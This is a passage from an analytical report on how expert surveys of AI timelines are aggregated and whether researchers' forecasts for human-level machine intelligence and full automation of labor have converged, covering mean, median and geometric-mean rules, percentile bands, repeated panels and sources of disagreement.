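For full automation of labor (FAOL), the same method gives about 90%. The median respondent's dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were only 60 years apart, while respondents' dates for a 50% chance ranged from 20 to 200 years away.

These estimates are rough. The median answers for 10% and 90% may have come from different people, so they may not show how wide a typical person's range was. Using the 15th or the 85th percentile of each set of answers instead gives 59% to 70% for HLMI and 76% to 84% for FAOL. Careless answers also count as disagreement. Even so, the estimates suggest that disagreement accounts for at least half of the uncertainty about HLMI and most of the uncertainty about FAOL, the milestone on which Tom Adamczewski found opinion so polarised.

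For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, then asked for economic forecasts under each scenario. This let them separate disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it. The differences between groups were also small compared with those inside each group, so for forecasts like these, publishing a separate average for each profession would still leave out most of the disagreement.

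### Ways of combining curves

The variance calculation describes an averaged curve, but forecasts can be combined in other ways. AI Impacts takes the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. It could instead have taken the median for each year, or chosen a probability such as 50% and combined the years in which the respondents' curves reach it. Adamczewski considered several of these methods when he reanalysed the 2023 answers.

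Taking the mean of the years fails here as it did for the raw answers, because a few enormous ones dominate it. The median works for both years and probabilities, and Adamczewski noticed that both give the same curve. He suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. A short argument proves it for an odd number of respondents whose curves rise continuously. The median probability in 2060 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents' curves have reached 50% by then. That happens exactly when more than half of their 50% dates fall in or before 2060, and so exactly when the median of those dates does. The same reasoning works for any other year and probability.

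The median curve reaches 50% at the middle respondent's 50% date. But the whole curve may not match any one person's view, because the respondent in the middle at 20% may be a different person from the one in the middle at 80%.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies the *N* respondents' odds together, takes the *N*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4 and 10% is odds of one ninth. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance of HLMI by 2050, and four of them answer 10%, 40%, 80% and 99%. The table shows the combined forecast for three possible answers from the fifth.

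| Fifth researcher's answer | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 46% | 40% | 16% |
| 0% | 46% | 40% | 0% |

The first two rows show the case for the third rule, the geometric mean. A researcher who answers 0.001% considers HLMI by 2050 about a thousand times less likely than one who answers 1%. Yet changing one answer from 1% to 0.001% moves the mean by only a fifth of a percentage point and doesn't move the median at all. If the researcher has good reasons for the extreme answer, the mean and median waste that information. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean's sensitivity to extreme answers theoretically appealing, but only where those answers should be taken at face value, and he worries that many of them are overconfident.

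In the last row, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, whatever everyone else answered, because the odds are multiplied together. A single answer of 100% would make the mean infinite, because its odds are infinite. If one researcher answers 0% and another answers 100%, the mean is undefined. This is normal in the 2023 data. In nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves.

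Computer arithmetic adds a further distortion. Software can store an extremely small probability accurately, but it rounds a probability equally close to 100% up to exactly 100%. Confident believers can therefore decide the result where equally confident sceptics can't. Better programming could fix the rounding, but not the problem of a respondent who really did answer 0%.

One fix is to cap the extremes, for example by treating every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. Statisticians call this winsorizing. It makes the calculation possible, but the analyst's choice of cap then largely determines the result. In the last row of the table, replacing the zero with 1% gives a combined forecast of 44%, and replacing it with 0.001% gives 16%. Adamczewski therefore rejected the method for a headline figure.

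He did use it to examine the mean, and found that for both HLMI and FAOL, the mean of the probabilities roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%. Using the mean is thus similar to treating every probability below 10% as 10%. He considers this cap extreme because the survey asks respondents when a milestone will become 10% and 90% likely, and it would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then distrust anything beyond them.

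The mean has another limitation even when every forecaster is reliable. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting to prove that a weighted average of different reliable forecasts isn't itself reliable. For example, if two forecasters start from even odds on an event, and each finds independent evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%, the average of their forecasts is 70%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would square the 7-to-3 odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average is too cautious because it counts the two pieces of evidence as one.

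The median and the geometric mean of odds would also give 70% in this example, so neither avoids the problem. One remedy is to push the combined forecast away from 50%, but by less when the forecasters share more evidence. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so the right adjustment for them could be small. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its averaged curves to show the full variation in the experts' views, and cautions that they aren't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the panel's forecasts.

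### Why the median curve is steeper

Adamczewski compared the mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations. In every case, the median was below the mean in the early years and above it later, and the median curve concentrated probability in a shorter period.

Suppose three researchers each spread their probability of HLMI arriving evenly over twenty years, the first from 2030 to 2050, the second from 2050 to 2070, and the third from 2070 to 2090. The mean of their cumulative probabilities rises steadily from 2030 to 2090, reaching 20% in 2042 and 80% in 2078, 36 years apart. The median is zero until 2050, because two of the three researchers are at zero until then. It then follows the second researcher's curve, reaching 20% in 2054 and 80% in 2066, 12 years apart, and 100% in 2070.

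Both curves reach 50% in 2060, but in 2045 the mean is 25% and the median is zero. A report that gave only the 2060 date would make the two rules look interchangeable. By the variance formula, the averaged curve has a variance of 300, of which about 33 comes from the researchers' own uncertainty and 267 from their disagreement. The median curve has a variance of only 33, because when everyone's curve has the same shape and differs only in timing, the median removes the disagreement entirely and leaves the uncertainty of one typical person.

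Real curves have different shapes, so the separation is less exact, but the effect is visible in the 2023 answers. In the fixed-years format, the median probability of FAOL within ten years was zero and the mean was 6%. Within twenty years, the median was 2% and the mean was 12%. Someone who saw only the medians might conclude that the respondents had practically ruled out FAOL by 2043, even though a minority gave it a substantial chance.

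The median can also be unstable when opinion is divided. In group B, where half the members are certain of 2030 and half of 2100, adding one person to the first half would raise the median probability for 2050 to 100%, while adding one to the second would lower it to zero. In a large group, the mean would hardly move. Adamczewski said he had "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and that he chose it only because it gives the same result whether it is applied to years or to probabilities.

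### What the choices do to the 2023 dates

The table compares two curves from the original analysis with Adamczewski's preferred curve, which includes both the HLMI and the FAOL answers.

| Answers used | Rule | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 | 792 |
| HLMI and FAOL | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

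Adamczewski's table prints 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but his text and the journal article both give 2116.

The year 2843 shows how much very late dates from some respondents can delay the mean. If a fifth of the curves are still near zero, the average can't exceed 80%, however certain everyone else is. Its 80% date therefore depends heavily on the respondents who expect the longest waits, and on how AI Impacts extended their curves beyond the years they were asked about. The original HLMI curve has the same problem to a lesser degree, taking 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%.

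Adamczewski's curve differs from the HLMI curve in two important ways. It includes the FAOL answers, and it uses the median instead of the mean. Using the median probably explains little of the 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073, because when he applied his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates came out very close to the original ones. Most of the gap must therefore come from including the FAOL answers. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, but as noted earlier, that barely changes an aggregate forecast.

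Including FAOL, the more distant milestone, moves every date later. Taking the median moves the 20% date later but the 80% date earlier. Together, the two choices move the 20% date from 2031 to 2048. At 80%, the median has the larger effect, so the date moves seven years earlier, to 2103.

Adamczewski argues for combining the milestones partly because HLMI and FAOL describe nearly the same event and should get nearly the same forecast. He also thinks readers will remember only one number whatever the survey team does, and that two numbers let them pick the one they prefer. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. The sample is small, but FAOL's later date was clearly getting less attention.

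But the combined date of 2073 depends on how the two questions are weighted. More people had answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two milestones equal weight. Nothing in the survey shows that the two wordings deserve equal trust, and giving HLMI more weight would have produced an earlier date. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in combining the answers this way. The combined date also hides how heavily respondents' dates depended on which question they got. For a reader who can take in two numbers, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL are more informative because the gap between them shows this effect.

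### Publishing the range beside the curve

Adamczewski is much more confident about another change, shading the area between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the individual curves. For full automation, the shaded area runs from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. A quarter of the curves are therefore still at 25% or lower in 2103, by which time the median curve has reached 80%.

The original charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves behind the aggregate forecast. They also had a shaded band showing the 95% confidence interval for the average, which readers could easily mistake for the range of expert opinion. The interval measures how much the average might change if AI Impacts drew another sample of the same size. If respondents' probabilities of HLMI by some year had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval for the mean of 1,714 answers would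 extend only about 1.4 points either way. Quadrupling the sample would halve the interval even if opinion stayed just as divided. Grace and colleagues explain in their caption that the band is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and that the forecasts had not converged.

For any year between 2030 and 2100, the average answer is 50% in all three imaginary groups, but the percentile bands differ. The middle half of answers is all at 50% in group A, but runs from 0% to 100% in group B and from 15% to 85% in group C. With the band, a reader could tell whether 50% was a shared opinion or an average of opposing ones.

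The band also leaves out information. A band from 25% to 75% could come from two camps, one at 25% and the other at 75%, or from opinions spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only a histogram of the answers for a given year would show which. Because the band treats each year separately, it can't show how steep the individual curves are. Drawing a few of those curves behind it, as in the original charts, would help. And because Adamczewski's band combines both milestones and both question formats, some of its width comes from the wording of the questions. Separate bands for HLMI and FAOL, each with the two formats shown apart, would measure disagreement more cleanly but make the chart more complicated.

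His proposals for shorter summaries are less satisfactory. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is better than a lone 50% date because it shows that the forecast covers decades. But both dates come from the median curve, which leaves out much of the disagreement, and the sentence drops the 1% to 60% range that would show it. Someone who read only that sentence might think that most experts put the chance by 2048 at about 20%. The 20% and 80% dates from the mean curve would reflect the disagreement, although readers still couldn't tell how much of the gap between the dates it caused. A short summary of the median curve therefore needs the range more than a summary of the mean does. The range could be added in one more sentence, such as "The middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 between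 1% and 60%."

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the report and said anyone could use the new code to run their own analysis. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts also planned to use the code for future editions of the survey. The December 2024 survey results still gave separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

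## Whether the answers have moved closer together

Between 2016 and December 2024, the median forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 45 years to 18. When researchers expect a milestone sooner, their answers have less room to differ in years, so a falling median can look like growing agreement even if they disagree as much as before.

### Gaps and ratios

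In the 2023 answers, the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI had a 15th percentile of 7, a median of 20 and an 85th percentile of 50. If every respondent halved their answer, these figures would become 3.5, 10 and 25 years. The gap between the 15th and 85th percentiles would fall from 43 years to 21.5, but the 85th percentile would still be about seven times the 15th. The table compares this case with two other hypothetical changes.

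| Answers for a 50% chance of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given in 2023 | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years | 43 years | 7.1 |
| Every answer halves | 3.5 years | 10 years | 25 years | 21.5 years | 7.1 |
| Every answer falls by five years | 2 years | 15 years | 45 years | 43 years | 22.5 |
| The outer answers move towards the median | 11.5 years | 20 years | 33 years | 21.5 years | 2.9 |

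Respondents have come to agree more only in the last row. Halving every answer shrinks the gap between answers by the same amount, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show more agreement.

Whether the gap in years or the ratio between waits is the better measure depends partly on what people disagree about. Suppose two researchers agree on how much work remains before HLMI, but one expects the field to get through it seven times as fast. Once the field has done half the work, both waits and the gap between them will have halved. The ratio will be unchanged, which is correct because the two still disagree just as much about speed. Now suppose they agree about speed, but one thinks the field also needs a breakthrough that will add 43 years. After five years, both waits are five years shorter. The gap is correctly still 43 years, but the ratio has tripled even though neither researcher has changed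 their mind. The ratio also grows while the gap stays the same in any group whose members keep their predicted dates as time passes.

The gap in years usually matters more for planning. A pension fund preparing for HLMI has half as many years to cover if the answers run from 3.5 to 25 years instead of from 7 to 50, even if researchers understand the problem no better than before.

Another possible measure is the range of probabilities that people give for a single year, such as 2050, but that range can widen from one survey to the next even if the respondents' dates are no further apart. Probabilities can't go below 0%, so they bunch together while a milestone seems remote and spread out as people start to take it seriously. In 2023, the middle 70% of answers ran from 0% to 10% for full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years, and from 0% to 60% within fifty.

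### What the four editions can show

A direct comparison needs the same percentiles of individual answers from every edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and only the 2023 edition has them, from Adamczewski's reanalysis. For 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) charts the respondents' fitted curves without giving percentiles. For December 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the aggregate dates but no measure of the spread of individual answers. These figures therefore don't show whether individual dates for HLMI have moved closer together since 2016. AI Impacts has released the anonymized 2022 answers, so anyone could calculate that year's percentiles and compare them with those for 2023.

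The charts show that opinion was already very divided in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* says that predictions "vary a lot", and that almost any combination of a year and a probability roughly matches some respondent's view. Adamczewski found much the same in the 2023 data. But curves can fill a chart whether two people typically differ by 20 years or 40, so these descriptions can't reveal a moderate narrowing.

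Several other published figures look like evidence that the answers have moved closer together. The next table gives three of them as waiting times, most of which are the forecast year minus the survey year.

| Pair of waiting times | Earlier survey | Later survey | Change in gap | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate forecast reaches 10% and 50% for HLMI | 7 and 38 years (2022) | 4 and 24 years (2023) | 31 to 20 years | 5.4 to 6.0 |
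| 50% for HLMI, fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions | 29 and 46 years (2022) | 17 and 34 years (2023) | 17 to 17 years | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| 50% for HLMI and for FAOL | 45 and 120 years (2016) | 18 and 74 years (2024) | 75 to 56 years | 2.7 to 4.1 |

Two of the gaps shrank, but none of the ratios did. The rise from 5.4 to 6.0 means little, because rounding a wait of about four years to a whole number can shift the ratio by more than that. The other two rows show that the answers still depended heavily on the wording of the question, and more than before in proportion to the wait.

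None of the three pairs measures disagreement between people. The aggregate curve combines that disagreement with each person's own uncertainty, and the other two pairs compare average answers to differently worded questions.

Individual respondents may have become more certain about when FAOL will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The gap between the 10% and 90% answers fell from 150 years to 60, and their ratio fell from 4 to 2.5. The 10% and 50% dates in the aggregate forecast also moved closer together. Grace and colleagues report that the 10% date was later in 2023 than in 2016, while the 50% date was earlier.

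These medians describe a typical person's range but don't show whether different people's ranges moved closer together. If people became surer of their dates while the dates stayed just as far apart, their forecasts would overlap less.

A statistically significant change in the forecast doesn't show that the answers have converged. Grace and colleagues tested the shift between 2022 and 2023 among people who got the fixed-probabilities question and found *p* = 0.0001 for HLMI and *p* = 0.0052 for FAOL. Differences that large would have been very unlikely if opinion hadn't changed. But they used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding a share of the highest and lowest answers. This keeps a few enormous answers from distorting the averages, but it also removes the answers that matter most for measuring spread.

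Researchers' impressions of how much they disagree are not a good measure of how far apart their answers are. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. According to Grace and colleagues, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Yet about 30% of people who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave a wait of at most 7 years or at least 50, when the median was 20. Some of them may consider that a moderate difference, or they may not know what their colleagues think.

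### The thinner band around the 2023 curve

The shaded band around the aggregate forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. The band is a confidence interval for the average, and Grace and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the larger sample, not to answers moving closer together.

For the average probability in a given year, the band extends on either side by roughly

1.96 × *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities and *n* is the number of people who answered. More agreement would make the band thinner by reducing *s*, but a larger sample makes it thinner too.

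The band could have narrowed even if disagreement had grown. Suppose everyone who took the survey answered the HLMI question, and *s* rose from 30 percentage points in 2022 to 45 in 2023. The band would extend 2.2 points either way with the 738 respondents of 2022, but only 1.7 points with the 2,778 of 2023. Not everyone answered the HLMI question, so the true figures differ somewhat, but the effect is the same.

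A reader who knows how many people answered can correct for this effect by multiplying the width of each band by the square root of its sample size. The results are proportional to the standard deviations, so comparing them would show whether opinion had narrowed. If AI Impacts got an answer from every AI researcher in the world, the average would have no sampling error and the band would vanish, however much the researchers disagreed.

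The preprint of the same article has another chart with similar-looking bars. For each milestone, Grace and colleagues drew a bar from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. They explained that these bars show the uncertainty participants expressed, not uncertainty about the average. Doubling the sample would therefore leave the bars roughly the same length. The bars are closer than the band to a range of opinion, though they also include each person's own uncertainty.

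### The same researchers, three years later

Each ESPAI edition draws a new sample, so the best evidence on whether researchers change their minds comes from asking the same people again. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 edition, as they report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They used the same definition of HLMI and the same question format. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016.

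The date by which the group gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, and the wait from each survey to that date grew from 46 years to 57. Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a gamma curve to each person's forecast, then building a single curve from the median shape and median scale. This method is less sensitive to extreme answers than averaging probabilities, but it leaves out much of the disagreement, so the combined curve is a poor guide to whether the 49 people had converged.

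The 14-year change was not statistically significant on either of the two measures Zhang and colleagues used. One was the largest vertical distance between the two years' curves. The other was the amount of probability that would have to move to make the curves match, multiplied by how far it would have to move. For each measure, they checked how often randomly reshuffling the answers between the two years produced a difference as large as the real one.

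A group of 49 is too small to detect a change of this size reliably. An increase from 46 years to 57 raises the natural logarithm of the wait by 0.21. If individual answers typically changed by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, the average change for 49 people would have a standard error of 0.14. The observed change would then be 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. The real variability could be smaller or larger, but when opinions differ this much, many people could plausibly have revised their dates considerably.

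When Zhang and colleagues analysed the two question formats separately, people who got the fixed-years question showed a significant change (*p* = 0.03), while those who got the fixed-probabilities question showed practically none (*p* = 0.86). If views had not changed, two tests would still produce at least one *p*-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real move towards later dates.

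The tests also compare the position and shape of the group's curve, not the distances between its members. The date could have moved from 2062 to 2076 because the people with the earliest dates chose later ones, which would have brought the group closer together, or because people who already had late dates chose even later ones, which would have spread the group further apart.

Alongside the recontacted group, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of conference authors in 2019. For this sample, they defined human-level AI as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The new sample's 50% date was 2060, and the 2016 survey's date, calculated with the same method, was 2058. The new definition is easier to satisfy than HLMI, so expectations might have shifted slightly later even though the dates are nearly identical.

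The two 2019 groups differed more clearly on narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. The new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones earlier than the 2016 respondents had. The recontacted researchers who were asked the fixed-probabilities question gave later dates for their milestones than they had in 2016 (*p* = 0.041). However, a test of all the recontacted researchers' milestone forecasts found no significant change.

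Both groups could be expected to give somewhat later dates in 2019, because they were asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 respondents were asked when it would be feasible. But someone who compared only the 2016 respondents with the new sample would have concluded that researchers had become more optimistic, although those who answered both times apparently had not.

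To make a further comparison, AI Impacts contacted everyone in 2022 who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before. Its page about the 2022 survey describes this group but gives no results for it. If enough people replied, their answers could show whether individuals' predicted dates moved closer together over six years.

### LEAP's repeated question

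The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more people who answered twice, but its repeated question concerns AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it between June and August 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists forecast where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, by assigning probabilities to its levels. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

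Of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One point is a large change on this scale, where it separates credit cards from electricity. Another 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (about 29 people) fell by more than a point, so people revised their views in opposite directions over the same nine months, with the same news available to everyone.

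Most individual forecasts were stable, but that is not evidence of agreement. If all 264 people had repeated their first answer exactly, 100% would have stayed within a point and the panel would have been as divided as before.

The averages show some signs of convergence. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts grew.

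Matched experts also became more likely to favour the same level. The share who gave the highest probability to a "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. This is the best evidence of convergence in any of the repeated surveys, but it should be read cautiously because an expert who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance could change favourites by moving two percentage points from one to the other.

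None of this shows whether the panelists' dates for human-level AI moved closer together. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2060 can think that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2040, and she may not change that forecast if she moves her AGI date to 2050. Two panelists could also agree on level 8 and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

LEAP's questions on single milestones would be a better test if the institute repeated them with the same experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. These are presumably the 75th and 25th percentiles, which would make the range 51 percentage points. Repeating the question would show directly whether that range had shrunk,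 although it could shrink partly because probabilities bunch together near 0% and 100%.

### Changes in who answers

The field's membership changes quickly enough to affect any comparison between ESPAI editions. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so at least half had started in that area around 2018 or later, after the 2016 survey. Differences between those two editions are therefore largely differences between two groups of people.

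Adding four venues in 2023 seems to have made little difference, but researchers leaving the sample could matter more. Frontier AI companies are publishing less and less at the six venues. If their researchers tend to expect HLMI early, the survey will lose more and more of its earliest forecasts, and the remaining ones may look more alike.

A rough calculation with 100 hypothetical respondents shows how large this effect could be. Their expected waits have a median of 20 years and the same proportional spread as the 2023 answers, with the 85th percentile about 7 times the 15th. If the ten people with the earliest dates stop publishing and drop out of the survey, the 15th percentile rises from about 7 years to 10, and the ratio falls to about 5.7. The median rises to between 22 and 23 years. The survey would then show a narrower range and a later date, even though nobody had changed their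 mind. Real departures would fit this pattern less neatly, since not every company researcher expects an early date.

Some evidence suggests that opinion inside these companies differs from opinion outside. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The participants agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves recursively, each helping to build a better one, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Interviews with only 25 people can establish that this divide exists, but not how large it is.

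*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by the frontier company Anthropic, reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Both milestones could arrive well before HLMI, and the staff include people who aren't researchers. The comparison with the public also doesn't show how far the staff's views differ from those of academics in AI. But since about nine in ten staff expect such a discovery within about four years, many of them probably expect HLMI early too, and a survey of conference authors will miss those who no longer publish.

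### Forecasts made outside the surveys

At the end of 2025, some well-known forecasters who had predicted early dates moved them later. In April of that year, the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems learn to code fully autonomously in 2027 and reach superintelligence later that year. That December, the group released a new forecast that put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own prediction as "around 2030".

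It is unclear whether the early forecasters and the surveyed researchers have moved closer together. The gap between them apparently shrank from 20 years to eight, as the forecasters' date moved from 2027 to 2034 and the ESPAI date for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042. But the forecasters were dating superintelligence, which is a different milestone from HLMI. The surveyed researchers also gave their answers in December 2024, four months before *AI 2027* appeared and a year before its forecasters revised their dates, and nobody knows what they would have said in January 2026.

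The size of the AI Futures Project's revision is also uncertain. The group had presented 2027 as the most likely year for autonomous coding, though some members expected it later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. Kokotajlo said the group's timelines already ran past 2027 when it published the scenario. The most likely year can come well before the year when the probability reaches 50%, because such forecasts give some probability to much later dates. Part of the apparent move from 2027 to 2034 may therefore come from comparing two different kinds of date.

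According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said many other people had also pushed their dates back during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. The range of opinion narrowed if most of them started with early dates, but it may not have changed if people with late dates postponed theirs as well. LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, so opinion didn't move the same way on every question.

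By late 2026, some experts were talking about very early dates again. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Such a statement gives the earliest date that someone considers plausible. Someone whose even-odds date is 2034 and someone whose even-odds date is 2045 could both agree with it, so it doesn't show whether their forecasts are closer together.

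The most recent poll of researchers, the small Cybernews one from October 2026, has no earlier edition to compare with, but its respondents still disagreed widely. Asked about superintelligence, 5.9% said it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years, according to Playtech.

They also disagreed about whether AI could already speed up its own research and development. Of the respondents, 26.2% said it already could, 21.4% expected it to within two years, 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% said it never would.

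Answers of "already here" make it harder to measure whether the answers have moved closer together. They amount to a wait of zero, and the latest answer can't be divided by zero to give a ratio. A repeat of the poll would have to compare the share of respondents choosing each answer, and check whether those who say "already here" and those who say "25 years" have the same capability in mind.

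## Why researchers give different dates

Two AI researchers may name dates decades apart because they answered differently worded questions, because neither had a settled view, because they come from groups with different outlooks, or because they disagree about AI itself. These causes overlap, and the surveys support only rough estimates of how much each contributes.

A factor can double the typical wait researchers give and still leave nearly nine-tenths of the variation in their answers unexplained. In October 2023, the middle 70% of respondents to the fixed-probabilities question gave waits of 7 to 50 years for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). On a logarithmic scale, those waits have a variance of about 0.9, the square of the 0.95 standard deviation calculated earlier. Suppose a factor splits a sample into two equal halves, and people in one half typically give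 waits twice as long as people in the other. This difference adds (½ ln 2)², or 0.12, to the variance, which is about 12% of the new total.

### Differently worded questions

The question format has an effect of exactly this size. The table uses figures from Grace and colleagues to compare that format with other ways AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in 2023.

| What AI Impacts asked about | Wait from 2023 |
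|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities format | 17 years |
| HLMI, fixed-years format | 34 years |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 years |
| Human-level performance in the respondent's own area of AI, projected from past progress | 19 years |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL), both formats combined | 93 years |

Question format explains about 12% of the variance in a sample that mixes the two formats. The choice of milestone matters more, since researchers forecast FAOL about 70 years later than HLMI. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. That difference would explain a little over a quarter of the variance in a sample split evenly between the two questions. The survey team still couldn't explain the gap in the December 2024 answers, according to Portfolio.

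People assigned to the FAOL question already give later dates when asked about individual occupations, before they reach the question about all occupations. In the 2023 aggregate forecasts, the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers both come after HLMI. No single person could consistently expect that, but the HLMI dates came from a different group. Perhaps picturing a particular demanding job makes people notice obstacles that they don't think of when asked about "every task".

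The 19-year figure comes from a less direct method. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues projected each area's remaining time by assuming the same rate of progress, then took the median. The comparison is loose because an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before HLMI arrives, but the result is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one.

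The wording of a question can shift a published date by decades, but it doesn't explain the range from 7 to 50 years, because that range comes from one question asked in one format.

### Different readings of the same question

People who read identical words may still picture different events. Dates for HLMI are very sensitive to how literally someone takes "every task".

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, received 164 complete responses to a survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent expected even odds that AI systems could together do 50% of the tasks people are paid for within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Since the wait doubled between 90% and 99% of tasks, a respondent to the AI Impacts survey who leaves out a few tasks that are hard to automate might give half the wait of a colleague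 who includes them, even if they agree about everything else.

The threshold also affected how many respondents thought the milestone possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated answers of more than 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave such answers for the 99% milestones, compared with five for the 50% milestone.

FAOL has a similar weakness, because its date depends on whichever occupation is automated last. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 answers were computing and mathematical jobs, 77 were jobs in the sciences, 56 were in healthcare, 49 in management and 39 in the arts, entertainment and media. Respondents who have mathematicians in mind are in effect forecasting a different technology from those thinking of nurses.

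Some respondents may also have estimated when AI would be adopted, although the survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake by describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and RAND's researchers missed the error when they checked it.

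Confusing when AI will be able to do a job with when it will actually do it could add many years to a date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and even odds that AI will actually do half of those jobs within ten years of that AI existing.

Nobody has measured how much of the 7-to-50-year range comes from different readings of "human-level AI". RAND's researchers judge that different definitions explain some of the disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that a substantial part remains even when people share the same definitions and information. They write that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

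### Answers composed in a few minutes

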